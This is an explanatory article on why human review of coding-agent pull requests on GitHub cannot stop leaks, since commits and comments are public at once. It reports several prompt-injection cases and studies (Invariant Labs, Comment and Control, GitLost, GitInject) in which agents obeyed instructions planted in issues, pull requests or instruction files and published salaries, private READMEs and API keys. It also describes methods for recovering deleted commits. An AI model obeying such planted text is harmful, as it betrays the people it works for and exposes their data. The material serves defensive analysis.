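# Why human review of agent pull requests does not prevent leakage

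## What does a human reviewer of an agent's pull request decide?

A coding agent is a language model that reads a software project and acts on it through tools, for example by changing files or posting comments. Many coding agents work on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code, using the same features as human contributors. When an agent finishes a task, it usually proposes its changes in a pull request, and a person then decides whether to add them to the project's main code. This decision is called merge review. According to GitHub's guidance for enterprises, agents are already among the top contributors by number of pull requests in many organisations, so reviewing their work has become routine.

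### Repositories, branches and pull requests

GitHub's *About repositories* describes a repository as the place that holds a project's code, its other files and each file's revision history. Anyone on the internet can read a repository set to public, even without a GitHub account. A repository set to private is open only to its owner, people the owner has shared it with and, if an organisation owns it, certain members of that organisation.

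A commit is a saved change to one or more files. It has a unique identifier, a record of who made it and usually a short message describing it, according to GitHub's glossary. A branch is a parallel version of the code in the same repository, where people can work without affecting the main version. Merging applies the changes from one branch to another. An issue is a discussion thread about a bug, a task or a suggested improvement, and in a public repository anyone can open one.

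A pull request is a proposal to merge one branch into another. It includes the description, comments, commits, automated test results and the diff, a line-by-line display of what the change adds and removes. GitHub's *About pull requests* gives the usual order of work: create a branch or a fork (a copy of the repository under another account), commit changes to it, open the pull request, discuss and review it, and merge it. The branch, the commits and the pull request therefore already exist when review begins.

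GitHub's own coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, works in much the same way. A user can assign it an issue, mention it in a comment on an existing pull request, or set it to run on a schedule. It can then read the code, edit it and run tests in a temporary environment on GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. It creates a branch, writes the commit messages and pushes (uploads) the commits to GitHub. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, it can change only one repository per task, on one branch, with at most one pull request.

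Since March 2026 the pull request has been optional. GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced that the agent could put code on a branch without opening one. Under the procedure in GitHub's *Research, plan, and iterate on code changes with Copilot cloud agent*, the user waits for the session to finish, reads the diff and then chooses between further changes and a pull request. A person can therefore review the work before a pull request is opened, but only after the agent has put the code on a branch.

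### Prompt injection

Agents also read what other people write, which exposes them to prompt injection. In this attack, someone plants text in material the agent will read, and the agent follows it as if its user had written it. *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces Enabled Copilot to Leak GITHUB_TOKEN* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the indirect form as a malicious instruction, inside content a language model processes, that causes the model to produce unintended outputs or take arbitrary actions. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text and cannot reliably separate them. On a public repository, the attacker needs no special access, since anyone can open an issue. If a maintainer assigns that issue to an agent, the agent reads all of it.

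### Required approvals

Administrators can make review compulsory before merging by protecting a branch, usually the main one. GitHub then blocks all merges into that branch until certain conditions are met. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, an administrator can require a fixed number of approving reviews, either from people with write permission or from the designated owner of the affected code. GitHub records the state of the diff at approval and can discard the approval if later commits change that diff. Another setting requires that the latest version be approved by someone other than the last person who pushed. By default, these rules don't apply to people with admin permission, but the repository can be configured to include them.

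Organisations can require approvals from particular teams for particular files and folders, an option that became available to all GitHub customers in February 2026 (*Required reviewer rule is now generally available*). GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that a person who asks Copilot for a pull request cannot supply the approval that the repository requires, so another reviewer must approve it.

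If a project turns on all of these settings and applies them to administrators too, no one can merge a change into the main branch alone. But the settings only control what enters the protected branch. Reviewers have to read a change before they approve it, so it must first be pushed to another branch of the same repository or to a fork, which has the same visibility as the original. In a public repository, the proposed change is therefore public before it is approved.

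An administrator can restrict who may create branches whose names match a pattern, and a broad enough pattern would keep an agent from pushing any new branches. This comes closer than other branch settings to controlling what an agent writes, but it doesn't involve anyone reading the text and judging whether outsiders may see it.

### Integrity and confidentiality

Security engineers treat integrity and confidentiality as separate properties. A codebase has integrity when it contains only changes that the right people have accepted. Information is confidential when only people entitled to it have read it. Merge review protects integrity. Rejecting a pull request that contains a backdoor fully achieves this, because the backdoor never enters the codebase.

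If the same pull request also contains a customer's contract terms, closing it keeps them out of the main branch but doesn't change who has already read them. A leak happens when private code, credentials or other confidential data reaches readers who had no right to it, so it can happen through a pull request that nobody merges or through a comment, which is never merged.

Reviewers' instructions fit this division. GitHub tells enterprises to review agent-written code at the pull request stage for "quality, accuracy, and guideline adherence". Its sample instructions for an automated reviewer include blocking the merge if secrets are exposed. That is reasonable in a private repository, where only people with access could have seen the secret by then, but in a public repository anyone can still read the secret on the branch after the merge is blocked.

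### GitHub's safeguards for Copilot cloud agent

GitHub's documentation on the risks of Copilot cloud agent describes the two kinds of risk separately and lists the measures that address each.

| Risk | What GitHub does about it |
|---|---|
| The agent's code contains vulnerabilities | Runs code analysis, dependency checks and a scan for keys and tokens; gets a second opinion from Copilot code review |
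| The agent can push code changes | Lets only people with write access start the agent; confines it to one branch; requires a human to review and merge; bars the requester from approving; holds back automated workflows until a person approves them |
| The agent can leak sensitive information | Restricts the agent's access to the internet |
| Issues and comments can carry injected prompts | Filters out hidden characters and hidden comments |
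| Administrators can lose sight of the agent's work | Signs commits; keeps session logs and audit events |
| Automations start the agent without a person | Ignores events from people without write access by default; lets the owner choose the agent's tools |

In this list, GitHub presents human review before merging as a safeguard against the risk that the agent pushes code. For the risk of leaks, it lists only restricted internet access. GitHub acknowledges that the agent "could leak" information "either accidentally or due to malicious user input".

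Some measures from other rows also help with confidentiality. The scan for secrets can catch an API key, and the agent tries to fix what the scan finds before it completes the pull request. But such scans look for credentials, and a private pricing function or a customer list looks like ordinary code or text. The hold on automated workflows is a stronger example, because a person decides before the workflows run. Workflows can have access to secrets, and the hold prevents an agent's unreviewed code from running with them. But the person decides only whether to run code that is already in the pull request.

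GitHub's filter against injected prompts is also partial. It withholds from the agent any comments by people without write access, and it strips out text that an attacker has hidden from human readers. But it doesn't remove an instruction written in visible English inside an assigned issue.

The list does not include publication approval, in which a person decides, before the agent posts something publicly readable, that the content may go out. The agent also does not ask for approval before using the tools that administrators can connect to Copilot, according to GitHub's documentation.

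### What the firewall covers

GitHub's one measure against leaks is to restrict the agent's internet access with a firewall, on by default, that checks outgoing connections against a list of permitted addresses. A planted instruction could get an agent to send a private file to a stranger's server with a single command, but the firewall makes that command fail unless the server is on the list.

GitHub's firewall documentation states that the firewall always permits the hosts that Copilot uses to interact with GitHub, whatever else an administrator allows or forbids. The default allowlist, which GitHub's *Copilot-Zulassungslistenreferenz* prints in full in German, adds public package registries and further servers for GitHub content. GitHub does not explicitly say that the firewall leaves branches, pull requests and comments alone, but it almost certainly does, because the agent delivers its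 work by writing to GitHub. Information can therefore still leak through a public repository even when the firewall blocks the route to an outside server.

GitHub lists other gaps in its firewall. The firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its command-line tool, not servers that connect the agent to outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall and that it is not a comprehensive solution.

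When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request, or to a comment on it, showing the blocked address and the command that made the request. If the command contained private data, the warning might repeat that data in public. In its description, GitHub does not say whether it redacts such data.

### The conditions for a leak

An agent can leak private data in this way only if it can access the data and write somewhere public. Removing either kind of access prevents such a leak, though the agent may still do bad work.

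Copilot's defaults limit how much private material the agent can see when it works on a public repository. The agent starts with a token (a credential that works like a password) that can only read that repository, so its GitHub tools show it little that the public cannot see. Administrators can replace the token with a broader one, and they often have a good reason, because a bug in one repository can have its cause in another. Private material can also reach the agent by other routes. An MCP server may connect it to an internal database. When a user starts a session from Copilot Chat, the agent receives the context of that chat, including anything the user pasted into it.

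Once both conditions hold, an attacker's planted instruction or an ordinary mistake can cause the leak, and the leak can be large. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reported that coding agents had posted more than 13,000 internal screenshots, including billing records, to public GitHub repositories, affecting over 300 organisations.

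Only people with access to a private repository can see its branches, pull requests and comments. This prevents the worst outcome, but not every leak. A salary file that only three people may open still leaks if an agent commits it to a repository with two hundred readers. An administrator can also make a private repository public later.

### An invented example

A hypothetical maintainer owns two repositories. One is a public library that calculates invoice due dates, and strangers use it and report bugs. The other is her company's private billing repository, which uses the library and also contains customers' names and the discount each has negotiated.

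She runs one coding agent on the library using GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs coding agents inside GitHub's automation service. The default token cannot reach any other repository, according to GitHub's documentation. Because faults in the library tend to show up first in billing, she has given the agent a personal access token that can read both repositories and write to the library. The library's main branch is protected, and a colleague must approve every change to it.

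A user opens an issue reporting that the library puts due dates on the wrong day in months with 31 days. The agent searches the billing repository for code that calls the faulty function and finds an invoice that shows the error. It copies the invoice into the library as a test, including a customer's name and an 18 per cent discount, then fixes the bug and opens a pull request.

An attacker could cause a similar leak by writing an issue that asks for "a realistic example from any project that uses this function". Either way, the colleague opens the pull request the next morning, sees the customer's name and rejects the change. The rejection keeps the invoice out of the main branch, but the pull request has already been public all night.

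## When does an agent's output become public, and can it be withdrawn?

In a public GitHub repository, a commit becomes public as soon as the agent pushes it, and a comment as soon as the agent posts it. In the invented example, the customer's name was therefore public before the pull request existed.

The table below assumes a public repository with default settings. A hash is a commit's unique identifier. The events feed is GitHub's public list of recent activity. A webhook is a message that GitHub sends to another program when something happens in a repository.

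| Output | When it becomes readable | Who can read it | Who hears of it | What deletion leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch and its name | At the push | Anyone | Events feed, webhooks | The commits, for anyone with the hash; the name in archived events |
| Commit and its message | At the push | Anyone | Events feed, webhooks | Clones and forks; a cached page under the hash; pull requests that refer to the commit |
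| Pull request title and description | On opening, draft or not | Anyone | Watchers by email, events feed, webhooks | Emails; a closed pull request stays readable, with earlier wording in its history |
| Issue comment | On posting | Anyone | Watchers and participants by email, events feed, webhooks | Emails; after an edit, the old text in the edit history |
| Review comment | When the reviewer submits it | Anyone | Watchers and participants by email, events feed, webhooks | The same as for an issue comment |
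| Workflow log and artifact (a file the run saves) | During or after the run | Anyone signed in to GitHub | The person who set off the run, webhooks | Downloaded copies; GitHub's own copy expires after 90 days by default |
| Agent session log | While the session runs | The user who started it; others if that user shares it | The user | The link to the log in the commit message |

The session log could be the most revealing of these outputs, since it can include material the agent read but did not use. GitHub's *Manage and track agents* describes session data as private by default, with an option to share a session for viewing only. According to Visual Studio Code's *Save, sync, and query session history*, anyone with access to the repository can see a shared session's prompts, responses and file changes. In a public repository that could mean everyone, although the page also calls the recipients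 "repository collaborators".

GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) announced that each Copilot commit message would carry a permanent link to the full session log. In a public repository, outsiders can see from the link that a log exists, but GitHub's descriptions leave unclear whether they can follow the link and read it.

### Copies that leave GitHub

When someone opens a pull request or posts a comment, GitHub emails the text to people watching the repository. The project can edit the comment a minute later, but the email keeps the original wording. If the project has used webhooks to connect GitHub to a chat channel or task tracker, those services may also store the text, and deleting it on GitHub does not delete their copies.

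Anyone can query GitHub's events feed without an account or a key, according to Brizinov's *How I Scanned all of GitHub's “Oops Commits” for Leaked Secrets*. The feed covers pushes, comments, new issues and pull requests in all public repositories. Brizinov puts the usual delay at a few seconds, but GitHub warns that events can take from 30 seconds to six hours to appear, depending on the time of day.

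A feed response contains at most 300 events, none older than 30 days, according to GitHub's documentation. But a project called GH Archive has been recording the feed for more than a decade and offers the records as hourly files. A record of a push contains commit hashes rather than the files the agent changed, but a hash is enough to fetch the commit from GitHub.

### What remains on GitHub

Comments and descriptions have an edit history that anyone with read access can open, which in a public repository means everyone. According to GitHub's *Tracking changes in a comment*, the comment's author or anyone with write access can delete a revision from this history. The old text then disappears from GitHub, though the history still shows who made the edit and when. This works reasonably well for text, except for copies already sent by email or webhook.

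Commits are much harder to remove. A branch is a name that points to a commit, so deleting the branch removes the pointer and leaves the commit in place. A force push, which overwrites a branch with a different history, also leaves the old commits behind. According to GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository*, they may still be accessible in clones and forks, in cached pages under their hashes, and through any pull request that refers to them.

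When someone opens a pull request, GitHub creates another reference to its commits. This reference contains the pull request's number and remains after the branch is deleted, and project members cannot change or delete it. GitHub's *Checking out pull requests locally* gives the command for downloading the commits, so that others can continue the work if an author stops responding or deletes their fork. The same command retrieves a customer's invoice committed in a pull request, even if the project rejected that pull request a year ago.

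Forks add to the problem because GitHub saves space by storing a repository's commits together with those of its forks, as GitGuardian's *Demystifying GitHub Cached Views* explains. Each fork keeps only its own list of references, so a commit deleted from one repository stays visible through the others. GitGuardian dates the first reports of this behaviour to 2018. *How bad can it git?* (2019), a summary of an academic study of leaked secrets, quotes the researchers' finding that they could recover the full contents of deleted commits.

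Truffle Security, which makes the credential scanner TruffleHog, has studied this in more detail. Leon, in *TruffleHog now finds all Deleted & Private Commits on GitHub*, used the term Cross Fork Object Reference for cases where one fork gives access to commit data from another, even if that other fork is deleted or private. When the company reported the behaviour, GitHub replied that it was intended. Truffle Security's *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub* accepts that GitHub had documented the behaviour, but argues that the average user assumes the line between public and private repositories is a security boundary.

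An outsider still needs the hash to find a deleted commit. Truffle Security found that the first four characters are enough if no other commit in the repository shares them. Each character has 16 possible values, so there are 65,536 combinations. Brizinov estimates that trying them all takes a day or two for a single repository, which is practical for someone interested in one company but far too slow to search all of GitHub.

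### Brizinov's search for deleted commits

Brizinov avoided the guessing by using GH Archive. Developers who push a secret by mistake often move the branch back to the previous commit and force-push. At the time of the study, the public events feed recorded this as a push with zero commits and included the hash of the commit the branch had pointed to before, which was the one the developer was trying to hide.

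Brizinov collected every such event since 2020, fetched the abandoned commits from GitHub and ran TruffleHog on them to look for working credentials. The search turned up thousands of active secrets and earned about $25,000 in bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of security flaws. MongoDB credentials were the most common, many of them from students' side projects. GitHub tokens and Amazon cloud keys brought the highest payments.

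One token gave administrator access to all the repositories of Istio, networking software that Google, IBM and many other companies use. An attacker could have used it to change the code that those companies install. Istio's maintainers revoked the token quickly after Brizinov reported it.

In *How to Scan Force Pushed Commits for Secrets*, Leon estimated from the same kind of data that tens of millions of abandoned commits are publicly accessible. Brizinov found an abandoned commit in a random sample from the archive that was still readable after ten years, and suspects that GitHub keeps such commits forever, though this is an inference from outside the company.

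### Asking GitHub to remove a commit

A repository owner can have a commit removed from GitHub's servers. The owner first rewrites the repository's history and force-pushes the result, then asks GitHub Support to delete the affected pull requests or cut their links to the data, remove the cached pages and erase the commit from storage. Support will do this only if the owner has cleaned up every other reference and no fork still refers to the data. If a fork does, the repository owner has to persuade the fork's owner to delete it, and GitHub will not supply contact details.

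Rewriting the history also changes the hash of every later commit, and GitHub warns that this can draw attention to the data. Someone with an existing clone will notice that the two histories differ and can compare them to find what the project removed.

### How quickly outsiders find exposed credentials

Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* is the best recent measurement of how quickly someone tries a leaked key. The company placed one Amazon key in a public repository on each of GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket. The keys were canary tokens, which give no access but alert their owner when someone tries them. The GitHub key drew 43 attempts in the first hour and the GitLab key drew two. Nobody tried the Bitbucket key in 48 hours.

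Truffle Security attributes the difference to how easily a program can follow new activity on each site. GitHub's events feed lists new pushes from all public repositories, and scanners check it every few minutes. GitLab's equivalent takes more work to process, and Bitbucket has no way to filter by recent activity. Truffle Security tells developers they have about five minutes before automated scanners find a key on GitHub.

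Truffle Security's test was small, with one repository per site. An attempt to use a key doesn't prove bad intent, since some scanners belong to security companies and researchers who want to warn the owner. But an owner can't tell in advance who will find the key first. GitHub has claimed that exposed secrets are typically "exploited in seconds", which is faster than the test supports. GitHub also counted more than 39 million secrets leaked on its site in 2024.

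These figures all cover credentials, which a program can test automatically. They don't measure how quickly outsiders find a customer list or a pricing function.

### How long agent pull requests wait for review

Most research on review times uses AIDev, a dataset of more than 900,000 pull requests by coding agents, first described in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025). Its most detailed part covers 33,596 pull requests by five agents, created between December 2024 and July 2025 in repositories with more than 100 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users).

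Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* that human reviewers commented on only 7,408 of these, or 22 per cent. They measured the delay before the first comment but published it only as a standardised comparison between agents, not in hours. The median time until someone merged or closed the pull request ranged from about one minute for OpenAI's Codex to 13 hours for Copilot.

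Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that 57.7 per cent of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes. Many of the fastest merges had no recorded review, and merged pull requests that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours, so the short times don't show that reviewers often reach a change before the scanners do. Some developers may have read the change in the agent's own interface before opening the pull request, but GitHub's records don't show this.

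Rejected pull requests matter more here, because a reviewer who spots private data should reject the change. Rejection is common and slow. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) counted 4,274 rejections among 11,048 closed agent pull requests in popular repositories. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' attempts to make software faster, found that rejection took a median of 24.3 hours, compared with 1.2 hours for merging. A quarter of the rejections took more than a week.

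Some of those rejections may not have involved a reviewer. The coding agent Devin closes its own pull requests after seven days without activity. The study found 37 such closures, 26 of which had no human comments.

Closing times overstate the wait for review if a reviewer looks early and decides late. LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) instead measures how long a pull request waits before someone starts reviewing it. A quarter of agent pull requests waited more than 1,055 minutes (about 17 and a half hours), while a quarter of those written without AI waited more than 201 minutes. LinearB sells software for measuring programming teams, and its customers probably work mostly in private repositories, so these figures describe reviewers' habits more than public exposure.

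*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agent pull requests merged without review fell steadily over the period studied. But in projects that skip some reviews, 69 per cent of agents' changes to tests were merged without review, compared with 25 per cent of their bug fixes. Tests are a likely place for an agent to put a realistic example copied from private data.

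Automated reviewers are much faster than people. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), the median wait for a first AI review was 1.2 minutes when the author and reviewer were different products and 4.7 minutes when they were the same. An AI reviewer might therefore find a leaked key before an outside scanner does. But it still reads the pull request after publication, and any comment it posts describing the leak is public too.

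### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time between publication and the first human look at what the agent published. Merge review comes too late to prevent a leak whenever

**time to first outside read < time to first human review.**

Even a reviewer who recognises every piece of private data can't prevent a leak if an outsider reads the data before the review. In Truffle Security's test, that took about five minutes for a credential on GitHub. Review often takes several hours, and for a rejected pull request it may take a day.

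How soon an outsider reads ordinary text in a pull request is unknown, but a simple model shows how much it matters. Suppose outsiders read a repository's new pull requests at random moments, at an average rate of λ per hour. If a pull request waits W hours for review, the chance that at least one outsider reads it in that time is 1 − e^(−λW). With one outside reader a day and a 13-hour wait, the chance is 42 per cent. With one reader a month it is about 2 per cent, so in an obscure repository the reviewer will usually read the pull request before any outsider does.

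Reviewing a pull request before any outsider reads it helps only if the reviewer can then remove the data. Outsiders can still read a pull request after it is closed, and at an average of one reader a month, someone will almost certainly read it within a year. To contain the leak, the reviewer must therefore finish both the review and the removal before anyone outside reads or copies the data. GitHub sends emails and webhooks right after publication, so in a repository with outside watchers, that deadline passes almost immediately.

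### The invented example, hour by hour

The table below adds clock times, also invented, to the example of the agent that copied a customer's invoice into a public library.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 17:52 | A user reports that the library calculates the wrong due date in 31-day months. |
| 18:04 | The agent pushes a branch containing the invoice as a test. The customer's name and 18 per cent discount are now public. |
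| 18:05 | The agent opens a pull request and mentions the discount in the description. GitHub emails the description to everyone watching the library. |
| 18:09 | Five minutes have passed since the push. If the invoice had contained a working key, a scanner would probably have found it by now. |
| 20:31 | A programmer at a competing company, who watches the library because her own product uses it, reads the email. |
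| Wednesday, 09:10 | The maintainer's colleague opens the pull request and notices the customer's name. |
| 09:14 | The colleague closes the pull request unmerged. |
| 09:20 | The colleague deletes the branch, edits the description and deletes the old version from its edit history. |
| 09:45 | The maintainer asks GitHub Support to remove the commit. |

The exposure lasted 15 hours and 6 minutes, and the first outside read came after 2 hours and 27 minutes. The colleague made the right decision within four minutes of seeing the change.

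A faster review would not have helped much. Russo found that pull requests with a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours to merge. If the colleague had looked after that long, it would have been about 20:17, a quarter of an hour before the competitor read her email, but the email had been in her inbox since 18:05.

At 09:20 the project page shows no trace of the invoice, but anyone who knows the pull request's number can still download it, at least until GitHub Support acts. If someone forked the library overnight and the fork refers to the commit, Support will not complete the removal until the fork's owner cooperates.

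### Deleting and rotating

A project could respond to a leak by deleting the material and rotating any exposed credentials, which means cancelling each key and issuing a new one. Rotation is sound advice for credentials, and GitHub and Truffle Security both recommend it, because a cancelled key is useless no matter how many people have copied it. Truffle Security also built an automated workflow that detected a GitHub token in a new push and cancelled it 12 seconds later, ahead of every scanner in its canary test.

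Most owners don't revoke leaked secrets. Truffle Security found more than 22,000 working secrets on GitLab and Bitbucket in autumn 2025 and told the people affected. Six months later, 80.9 per cent of the secrets still worked. In a third of the repositories with live secrets, the developer had tried to fix the leak by overwriting the file, which left the key in the commit history. Leon's *74% of publicly leaked keys are never revoked* tracked 10,000 secrets leaked on GitHub and found 74 per cent still valid after 31 days.

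Even organisations that specialise in security can fail to revoke leaked keys. In May 2026 the news site Krebs on Security reported that a contractor for CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had exposed credentials in a public GitHub repository. The repository came down within hours, but according to *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live*, a key in it that gave write access to all of CISA's code on GitHub still worked two days after the report.

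Better habits and automation could fix much of this, but only for credentials. Under GitHub's removal policy, Support helps remove sensitive data only when it decides that rotating credentials can't deal with the risk. Changing the customer's discount in the example wouldn't make the leaked figure useless, because a competitor who has read it knows what price to beat, and another customer who pays more knows what to ask for. The company could rewrite a leaked pricing function, but anyone who has read the original would still know how the company sets its prices.

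## How has private data leaked before anyone could merge?

Since May 2025, security researchers have shown that a stranger can get a coding agent to publish private data by writing an issue or pull request that the agent reads. The data has appeared in pull requests, comments, workflow logs and commits. Most known cases are demonstrations, but some organisations have suffered real losses.

### Private details in a public pull request

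In *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), the security company Invariant Labs connected Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app, to a GitHub account through GitHub's official MCP server. For the demonstration, the company had set up a public repository containing a simple Pac-Man game and several private repositories containing personal projects and information about their owner. The agent could read all of them and open pull requests on the game.

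The attacker only had to open an issue on the game's repository. The owner then asked the agent, which ran on Claude 4 Opus, to look at the game's open issues. When the agent read the attacker's issue, it fetched information from the owner's private repositories, committed it and opened a pull request on the game's repository. The pull request named one of the owner's private projects and disclosed the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

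Before publication, a person had only made an ordinary request. Claude Desktop also asks its user to confirm each action, unless the user has switched on "Always Allow".

Merge review could have kept the salary out of the game's main code, but the pull request had already made it public. An outsider also reads the data sooner in an attack than in an accidental leak, because whoever planted the issue is waiting for the result and knows where to look.

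Invariant Labs did not consider this a bug in GitHub's server, since every tool worked as intended, and argued that GitHub alone could not fix the problem with a patch. The company had an interest in that conclusion because it sells software for monitoring agents, which it recommended as a remedy. The argument is still sound, because GitHub's server receives valid requests from an authorised user and cannot reliably detect that a stranger's issue prompted them.

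### Credentials in comments, logs and commits

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published Comment and Control, an attack he had worked on with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan confirmed that it worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub Copilot Agent. Projects run these agents on GitHub Actions for jobs such as checking a new pull request for security flaws.

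The agents could leak something valuable without access to a second repository, because a workflow often has its own credentials, such as the key that lets the agent call its language model. In Guan's account, which ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces, the agent reads a pull request title or issue body, treats the text as part of its task and uses its tools to act on it. According to a news report that ThreatCluster also carries, the researchers showed how to steal Anthropic and Gemini keys, several GitHub tokens and any other secret available to the workflow, including those shared across an organisation.

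The agents leaked credentials through GitHub itself. VPN Central's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot* lists pull request comments, issue comments and commits as the routes. VibecodedThis' *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments* reproduces a workflow log in which Claude Code leaked an API key. OODAloop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* describes a test in which Guan put an instruction in the title of a pull request and Anthropic's agent posted its own key as a comment.

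The attack's name is a pun on "command and control", the outside servers attackers usually use to direct an attack and collect what they steal. Guan's attack used GitHub's own pages for both purposes, so a firewall that blocks unknown servers would not have helped.

Private data can leak before a project's staff do anything. According to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*, GitHub Actions workflows can start automatically when someone opens a pull request or an issue. The danger is smaller for pull requests from forks because GitHub Actions does not give secrets to their workflows by default, according to OODAloop. But an agent that reviews outsiders' contributions needs a key to its language model, so a project that wants these reviews has a reason to change the default.

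Merge review does almost nothing to prevent these leaks, because comments and logs become public without being merged. Even if the maintainer rejects the stranger's pull request, the agent's comment stays public with the key in it. A reviewer can reject the key only when the agent puts it in a commit, and by then it is already public.

All three vendors paid Guan for reporting the flaw, according to VibecodedThis, but none published an advisory or assigned a CVE, the public identifier that security tools use to track known flaws. A project running one of these agents therefore had to learn about the flaw from Guan or the press.

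### A private README in a public comment

In July 2026 the security company Noma disclosed a leak through GitHub Agentic Workflows. Levi's *GitLost* describes how an attacker could get data from an organisation's private repositories by posting an issue in one of its public ones.

Noma's workflow ran whenever an issue was assigned, read the issue's title and body, and posted a comment in reply, according to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026). It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Noma's researchers wrote an issue that looked like a follow-up from a vice president of sales after a customer meeting. The agent then fetched the README files (project introductions) from a public and a private repository and posted them in a public comment, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability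 Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*.

Noma used its own repositories for the test, according to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026). A README is usually one of the less sensitive files in a repository, but an agent that can read it can normally read the code too.

Whether a person acts before the reply is published depends on how the organisation assigns issues. A maintainer who assigns an issue by hand has at least seen the request, though not the reply. If a program assigns it, nobody has seen either. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that GitHub Agentic Workflows limits what an agent may write, but Noma's workflow had permission to post comments.

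Merge review could not have prevented the leak, because the agent proposed no code. Deleting the comment quickly might not have helped, because GitHub normally emails new comments to whoever opened the issue, in this case the attacker.

Noma told GitHub about the flaw before publishing it and proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. GitHub had not added the note when The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* appeared, and it did not respond to questions from the news site The Register.

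Noma compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which a website runs a visitor's text as a database command. Programmers largely solved that problem by separating commands from data. A commenter quoted by InfoQ doubts that the same fix is possible for agents, because people write to an agent to instruct it.

### How often such attacks work

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested agents more systematically than a single demonstration, which can prove that a leak is possible but not show how many agents are vulnerable. The researchers' software creates a new public repository, installs a real agent workflow, submits the attacker's contribution and inspects what the agent did. They tried eleven attacks on five workflows, with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline.

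Some attacks didn't apply to some workflows, which left 23 combinations, and 15 of those succeeded. The researchers ran each combination five times with each model they tested on it, and all five runs always gave the same result.

| Aim of the attack | Combinations tried | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Steal credentials | 10 | 5 |
| List the owner's private repositories | 3 | 1 |
| Make the agent overlook a flaw when it reviews code | 6 | 5 |
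| Run up the owner's bill for the language model | 4 | 4 |

Attempts to leak data by stealing credentials or listing private repositories succeeded in 6 of 13 combinations. In the one successful listing, anyone could start Cline's agent by mentioning it in a comment, and the agent publicly replied with a list of the owner's private repositories. In the credential thefts, the agent found a token or key on the machine running the workflow and copied it into a comment on the pull request.

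The most effective attacks used the instruction files that many projects keep for their agents, such as CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's. The workflow reviews a pull request by loading a copy of the project with the proposed change included, so a stranger's pull request can contain an instruction file that directs the agent reviewing it. Seven of the nine models tested followed the planted file in both attacks, and only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted. Attacks in the text of a pull request or an issue worked on fewer models, and six of the nine refused every attempt to steal data or sway a review.

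A stranger's pull request can include a file that rewrites the agent's instructions. That file takes effect when the agent runs, whether or not anyone merges the pull request, which a maintainer would probably reject.

Isbarov and colleagues also tested defences against nine attacks that arrive through pull requests and on five ordinary review tasks. One defence removed the agent's permission to merge, leaving that decision to a person. This is the closest to a direct test of merge review, and all nine attacks still achieved their original aims. Four of the nine steal credentials, which the table counts separately using the researchers' list of attacks that survived each defence.

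| Defence | Credential thefts that still worked (of 4) | All attacks that still worked (of 9) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Agent cannot merge | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Workflow does not save its GitHub token on the machine | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Agent has fewer tools | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Workflow removes Markdown files, including instruction files, before the agent starts | 1 | 3 | 4 |
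| Token setting, fewer tools and file removal together | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Only trusted authors can start the agent | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| All of these except the ban on merging | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The ban on merging stopped the agent from merging a bad change on its own, as intended. It did not prevent theft, because the agent could still read the credentials and post comments. The defences that prevented theft removed the token, the tools to find it, or the attacker's chance to address the agent. Changing the token setting takes one line and did not impair ordinary tasks. Admitting only trusted authors stopped every attack in the set, but outside contributors then get no automatic review.

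Holding an outsider's workflow until a maintainer approves it also prevents these attacks if the maintainer refuses. But Isbarov and colleagues point out that approval doesn't limit what the agent does next.

The 15 successes out of 23 do not measure how often real attackers succeed, because the researchers chose the attacks. With only five runs, an attack that worked every time could have a true success rate as low as 57 per cent, and one that always failed could have a rate as high as 43 per cent. The researchers reported the flaws to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before publishing them, so the vendors may have fixed some since.

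Testing on the live service made a difference, because when the researchers also ran a set of attacks through three existing simulators, the best simulator missed 10 of the 14 that worked on GitHub. Two attacks that used an instruction file also succeeded in every run on workflows the researchers wrote for two other code-hosting services, GitLab and Hugging Face.

Agents of this kind are common. In September 2026, a search of GitHub found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 to OpenAI's equivalent, and 1,600 to Google's. It is unknown how many of these workflows a stranger could exploit.

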